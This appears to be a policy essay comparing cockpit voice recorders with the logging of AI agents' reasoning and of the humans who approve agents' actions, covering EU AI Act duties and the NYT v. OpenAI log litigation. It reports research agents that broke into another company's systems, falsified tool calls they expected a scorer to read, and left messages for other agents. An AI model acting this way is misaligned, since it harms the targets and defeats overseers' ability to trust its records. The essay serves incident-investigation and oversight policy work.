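Training a model against its own record can make the record less informative, because the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, and suggested that this might explain why the agents did not seem to expect a scorer to read their reasoning. The same agents worked hard to falsify their tool calls, which they did expect a scorer to read. This difference is better evidence of an observer effect than IFALPA has offered for its claim that pilots behave differently on camera, although it concerns software that developers train by rewarding high scores.

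### Why developers withhold it

Pilots resist recording because they are the ones being recorded, while the main resistance to recording AI agents comes from the companies that own the models. OpenAI let the outside researchers read unredacted transcripts but controlled what they could publish. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 verbatim, and they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

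A company has a commercial reason for this restriction, because competitors could use a model's reasoning to learn how it works or to train their own models. But the restriction also prevents readers from checking a paraphrase against the original. The researchers did state that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

User privacy mattered little in this case, since the agents were working on test problems and OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data. It matters much more when the public uses an agent. Ezell and colleagues note that activity logs can contain personal information as well as users' instructions. The logs of an agent that books travel or reads email may include details about people who never agreed to use it. These people are more like the pilots' families than the pilots, because a disclosure could harm them even though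 they had no say in the recording.

Safety is another reason for secrecy. The Hugging Face transcripts contained working attack methods and other people's credentials, so publishing them in full could have helped criminals. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it also argued in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that a chain of thought would be useful for monitoring only if the company did not train it to follow content policies. OpenAI did not want to show users this unfiltered reasoning, and it acknowledged that competitive advantage had also influenced its decision to hide it.

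Pilots make a similar argument when they say that crews will speak less freely if others may hear them. In both cases, this concern is a good reason to keep the record from the public, but a weak one to keep it from investigators, who need the unfiltered version and can agree to protect it.

### The case for keeping it for investigators

Ezell and colleagues propose a division much like the one US law makes between a cockpit transcript and the tape. Incident reports would contain redacted logs or only the non-sensitive parts. Developers and the businesses that deploy agents would keep the complete logs, including the chain of thought, and give them to investigators on request.

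Ezell and colleagues leave the length of storage open, because longer storage costs more and puts more private information at risk. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend a similar default, with longer storage for riskier work such as financial decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law requires it, which might leave an investigator with no reasoning to read.

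The Hugging Face case suggests that 30 days can be too short. OpenAI took a week to connect the attack to its agents, and even a 25-hour cockpit recorder would have overwritten the evidence several times by then. OpenAI then traced the agents' habit of leaving messages for other agents to training runs in May, more than two months earlier. With a 30-day limit, investigators would still have had records of the attack but not of those training runs.

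Investigators can need the model as much as its log. After the UPS 2976 crash, the NTSB could use another MD-11 for comparison. Wijk and colleagues could not run tests on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the agents would have behaved the same way with solvable tasks or without a message board.

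*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and warns that collecting information does not by itself reduce risk. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. A European Union law will require logs from some AI systems. In the United States, as Platformer noted, OpenAI did not have to disclose this much detail publicly and gave the researchers access voluntarily.

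It also set the terms, which gave the researchers seven questions to answer about events up to 13 July. They could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI had responded, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. However, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data when they asked. On the forum LessWrong, where a version was posted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, commenters praised the work but objected to these limits. One asked for a neutral investigator with "NTSB-level access and editorial independence".

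The NTSB does not need an airline's permission to read a recorder, and an airline cannot remove passages from the NTSB's report. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason for this worry.

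## 2025 and 2026: recording the people who supervise AI agents

The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack read the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI's terms did not let them examine how well its staff had responded. Two weeks before the attack, people on call had advised that there was no need to stop the same test. No one can tell why from the agents' transcripts, which do not record what those people had seen, how many other alerts they were handling or what they believed they had the authority to stop.

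A human supervisor is someone who instructs an AI agent, approves its actions or is responsible for stopping it. The supervisor's instruction sets the limits of the task, and an approval can turn a proposal into an action. Software that asks for approval can easily store the answer and the account that gave it. This record can link the use of a shared control to one person, which an airliner's recorders often cannot do. Investigators would still have to find out whether that person knew what they were approving.

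### An approval after four seconds

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to clear old accounts from its customer database. At 14:02:10 the agent asks permission to run a command that it describes as deleting inactive records. At 14:02:14 a supervisor, signed in under her own name, clicks "approve". The command contains a mistake and deletes the records of 3,000 current customers.

The log holds the command, the request, her name and both times, but these don't establish whether she read the request. Investigators might conclude that she did not, since at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute she would have read only 16 words. But the screen may have shown only a ten-word summary, which she could have read in full. She may also have studied the full plan ten minutes earlier and recognised it. Or she may have set up a script to click for her without anyone reading the request.

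More detailed records could narrow this down:

| Extra record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The exact screen | Whether the faulty line was visible or hidden behind a link | Whether she looked at it |
| Time with the request open, and any scrolling | Whether she had time to read it | Whether she was reading or just waiting |
| The choices on offer | Whether she could edit, question or refuse the request, and which choice was the default | Whether she felt free to refuse |
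| Workload | How many requests she had handled that hour and how many were waiting | How tired or distracted she was |
| Her earlier decisions | How long she usually took and whether she ever refused | Whether she considered this request on its merits |

These suggestions come from the cockpit cases, not from AI law. An agent's log may store a command that the supervisor never saw in full, just as the flight data recorder at Kegworth may have stored engine readings that the pilots could not make out. The workload record could show that the company had given one person far too many requests to check, in which case her four seconds would be a result of its staffing.

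Investigators would want records of her ordinary approvals from the weeks before the accident, because they could learn little from a four-second approval without knowing how long she normally takes. She would not welcome this, since the company could also use those records to rank its staff. Pilots made a similar objection when Colgan Air wanted to sample voice recordings from routine flights.

The company could also make her type a reason for each approval, but that would record only what she typed, not why she approved. She might paste in the same sentence every time, or decide first and make up a justification afterward. An AI model's chain of thought has a similar weakness, because it can leave out what influenced the answer.

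Investigators could also interview the supervisor, which they cannot do with a crew who died. But the pilot in the 2017 Missouri helicopter accident survived, and the NTSB still could not explain why he left the fuel transfer pumps off. An honest supervisor may also be unable to explain a click she made out of habit.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act will require some records of this kind, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and those duties do not apply yet. Annex III of the Act covers many of these systems, including uses in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An amending law, the Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules,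 such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for some systems already on the market.

Four articles matter most for supervisors. The summaries of Articles 14, 19 and 26 follow the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024:

- Article 12 requires that a system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
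- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it. It must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep its own logs for at least six months.

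An agent that tidies a customer database would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act might not apply to the invented example. Where the Act does apply, *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to capture events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act does not specify which data to log, and that this depends on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. One provider might log every approval and how long it took, while another might log only the system's output.

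The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that picks a person out of a crowd. Under Article 12(3), these systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched and what input produced a match. They must also log "the identification of the natural persons involved in the verification of the results". The log will usually name more than one person, because Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for some police, border and asylum work.

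Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a draft company guide, overstates this rule. It lists the names of human overseers among the minimum log contents for every high-risk system, but Article 12(3) covers only biometric ones. If one of those made a mistaken identification, investigators would know from the log who had checked the match. The article does not require a record of how long each person looked, what else was on the screen or whether the second checker simply trusted the first.

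Article 26 also requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk system in the workplace, that they will be "subject to the use" of it. This clearly covers a warehouse worker whom an AI system evaluates, but it is less clear that it covers someone who supervises the AI. The supervisor would have a much stronger claim if her employer used a second AI system to score her approvals, because Annex III includes systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers. Even then, the employer would have to tell her about the monitoring, but the article would not require her agreement.

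### The demand for ChatGPT conversations

Pilots fear that others will use cockpit recordings for purposes the pilots never agreed to. The nearest counterpart in AI is *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case which the newspaper filed in December 2023 and other publishers later joined. ChatGPT conversations record people instructing an AI, sometimes about private matters. OpenAI stored these conversations to run its service, and the publishers wanted them as evidence of how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

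On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI had told users that it normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the order covered ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid accounts and most business software connected to OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or customers whose contracts said OpenAI would store nothing.

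OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. It still kept some from April to September because the newspaper wanted them, but it no longer had to keep any from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Lightcap said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data. Users could do nothing to stop OpenAI from keeping chats they had deleted. Pilots who can erase a recording from the flight deck have a little more control, although investigators may still be able to recover it.

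The publishers received a different, older set of conversations. They first asked for 120 million, then accepted a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample left out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

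According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Wang relied on three safeguards: the sample was a small part of the logs, OpenAI removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the publishers could use it. The closest aviation parallel is therefore the USAir 427 litigation, in which judges released a cockpit tape to lawyers under protective orders, rather than the television broadcast of the Delta tape.

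Stein's reasoning was less favourable to ChatGPT users than US law is to pilots. He held that the users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome disclosure. ChatGPT users had no statute like section 1154, which requires a judge to consider whether a transcript would be enough before releasing any cockpit audio.

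Removing the identifying details proved difficult. OpenAI used an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation and called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January 2026, about a week before the parties had to finish gathering evidence. Investigators of an AI accident would also have to remove enough detail that colleagues could not recognise the supervisor from her task, without losing the instruction that caused the accident.

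In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets of conversations, of 78 million and 10 million, and to agree with the publishers on how to protect users' identities. In July the publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked for sanctions against OpenAI, alleging that it had kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order and had replaced more than a million in the sample because the originals were gone. Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denied violating the order.

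If the allegation is true, it should concern accident investigators as well as litigants. Deleting records for ordinary reasons, such as a user's request, can change what a sample shows. The same could happen to approval logs if a company erased them on a 30-day schedule before anyone noticed the damage.

### When private notes become evidence

The case also reached much more private records. Wang's March order gave the publishers portions of a journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The journal first came to light in a separate lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI litigation.

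In September 2026 the publishers' lawyers made public parts of a filing that quoted executives' private remarks. The filing quoted Brockman replying "ah nice" to news that staff had found a way around the newspaper's paywall, according to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. Microsoft said that critical comments by one of its employees, also in the filing, reflected only his individual perspective.

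The remarks may well be relevant to whether the companies infringed copyright, and executives are not supervisors approving an agent's commands. But a supervisor who has to type her reasons for each approval would create the same kind of evidence. A frank note such as "not sure about this, but the queue is long" would be very useful to an accident investigator. It would be at least as useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, so a company's lawyers would probably advise staff not to write it.

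### How monitoring might change supervisors

Transport unions have already fought over this kind of monitoring. An employer could adopt the random checks that passenger railroads must use. It would review a random sample of approval logs and open a named person's full record only after an incident.

Research from transport suggests that monitoring could either help or hinder supervisors. Lorry drivers at both companies in the Virginia Tech study had fewer incidents after cameras were introduced. Zajonc's account implies that an audience would help a supervisor with routine requests but hinder her with unfamiliar ones, which may be the most dangerous. Neither source studied people approving software commands, so the results may not carry over to supervisors.

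Staff could also learn to look careful in the log. If managers treat a fast approval as careless, a supervisor can leave each request open for 30 seconds and then approve it without reading it. Investigators could then no longer rely on approval times, one of their few clues. Rail unions and IFALPA similarly predicted that crews would perform for the camera. This is more plausible here than in a cockpit, because waiting is easy and pilots have immediate reasons to pay attention while flying.

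### How the protection compares with a voice recorder's

An approval log would have much less protection in the United States than a cockpit voice recording, because sections 1114(c) and 1154 cover only transport recordings. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs, but these four articles contain little about what else companies may do with them.

| Question | Cockpit voice recording in the US | ChatGPT conversations in the Times case | Logs under the AI Act's four articles |
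|---|---|---|---|
| May investigators publish it? | The NTSB may not release the audio | Not an accident investigation | No specific ban |
| Can a litigant obtain it? | Only if transcripts would not allow a fair trial | Yes, with identities removed and under a protective order | No specific limit |
| Can an employer use it for discipline? | The 2024 FAA Act bars airlines from doing so | Not an issue in the case | No specific ban |
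| How long does it last? | Two hours on many aircraft, 25 on newer large ones | Normally up to 30 days after deletion, but longer under the 2025 order | At least six months |

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, would also protect European supervisors. It restricts employers from reusing personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose they collected it for. This purpose limitation is more flexible than the one pilots want, because it does not outright ban using a log for discipline or in court.

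Altman responded to the 2025 order by calling for an "AI privilege" to protect people's chats, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, later argued that private conversations "should not become collateral in a dispute over online content access". A New York Times spokesperson replied that "no ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI also had a reason of its own to keep the conversations out of court, because the publishers wanted to use them against it.

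A privilege like the one between lawyer and client would protect users more strongly than section 1154 protects pilots, since a judge can still release a cockpit tape. It might suit someone asking ChatGPT about an illness, but it could go too far for a supervisor at work, because it might let a company withhold the instruction that caused an agent's mistake. Ezell and colleagues propose instead that companies keep complete logs and give them to incident investigators on request.

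Lawmakers could follow aviation by giving investigators access and limiting everyone else's. Investigators would see the supervisor's screen, timings and notes. Litigants would have to show that a summary was not enough before obtaining these records, and employers could not use the notes for discipline. Employers would be the hardest to exclude. An airline has to remove a recorder from the aircraft to hear its pilots, but a company's approval log is already on its computers, and managers may need it every day to run the agents.
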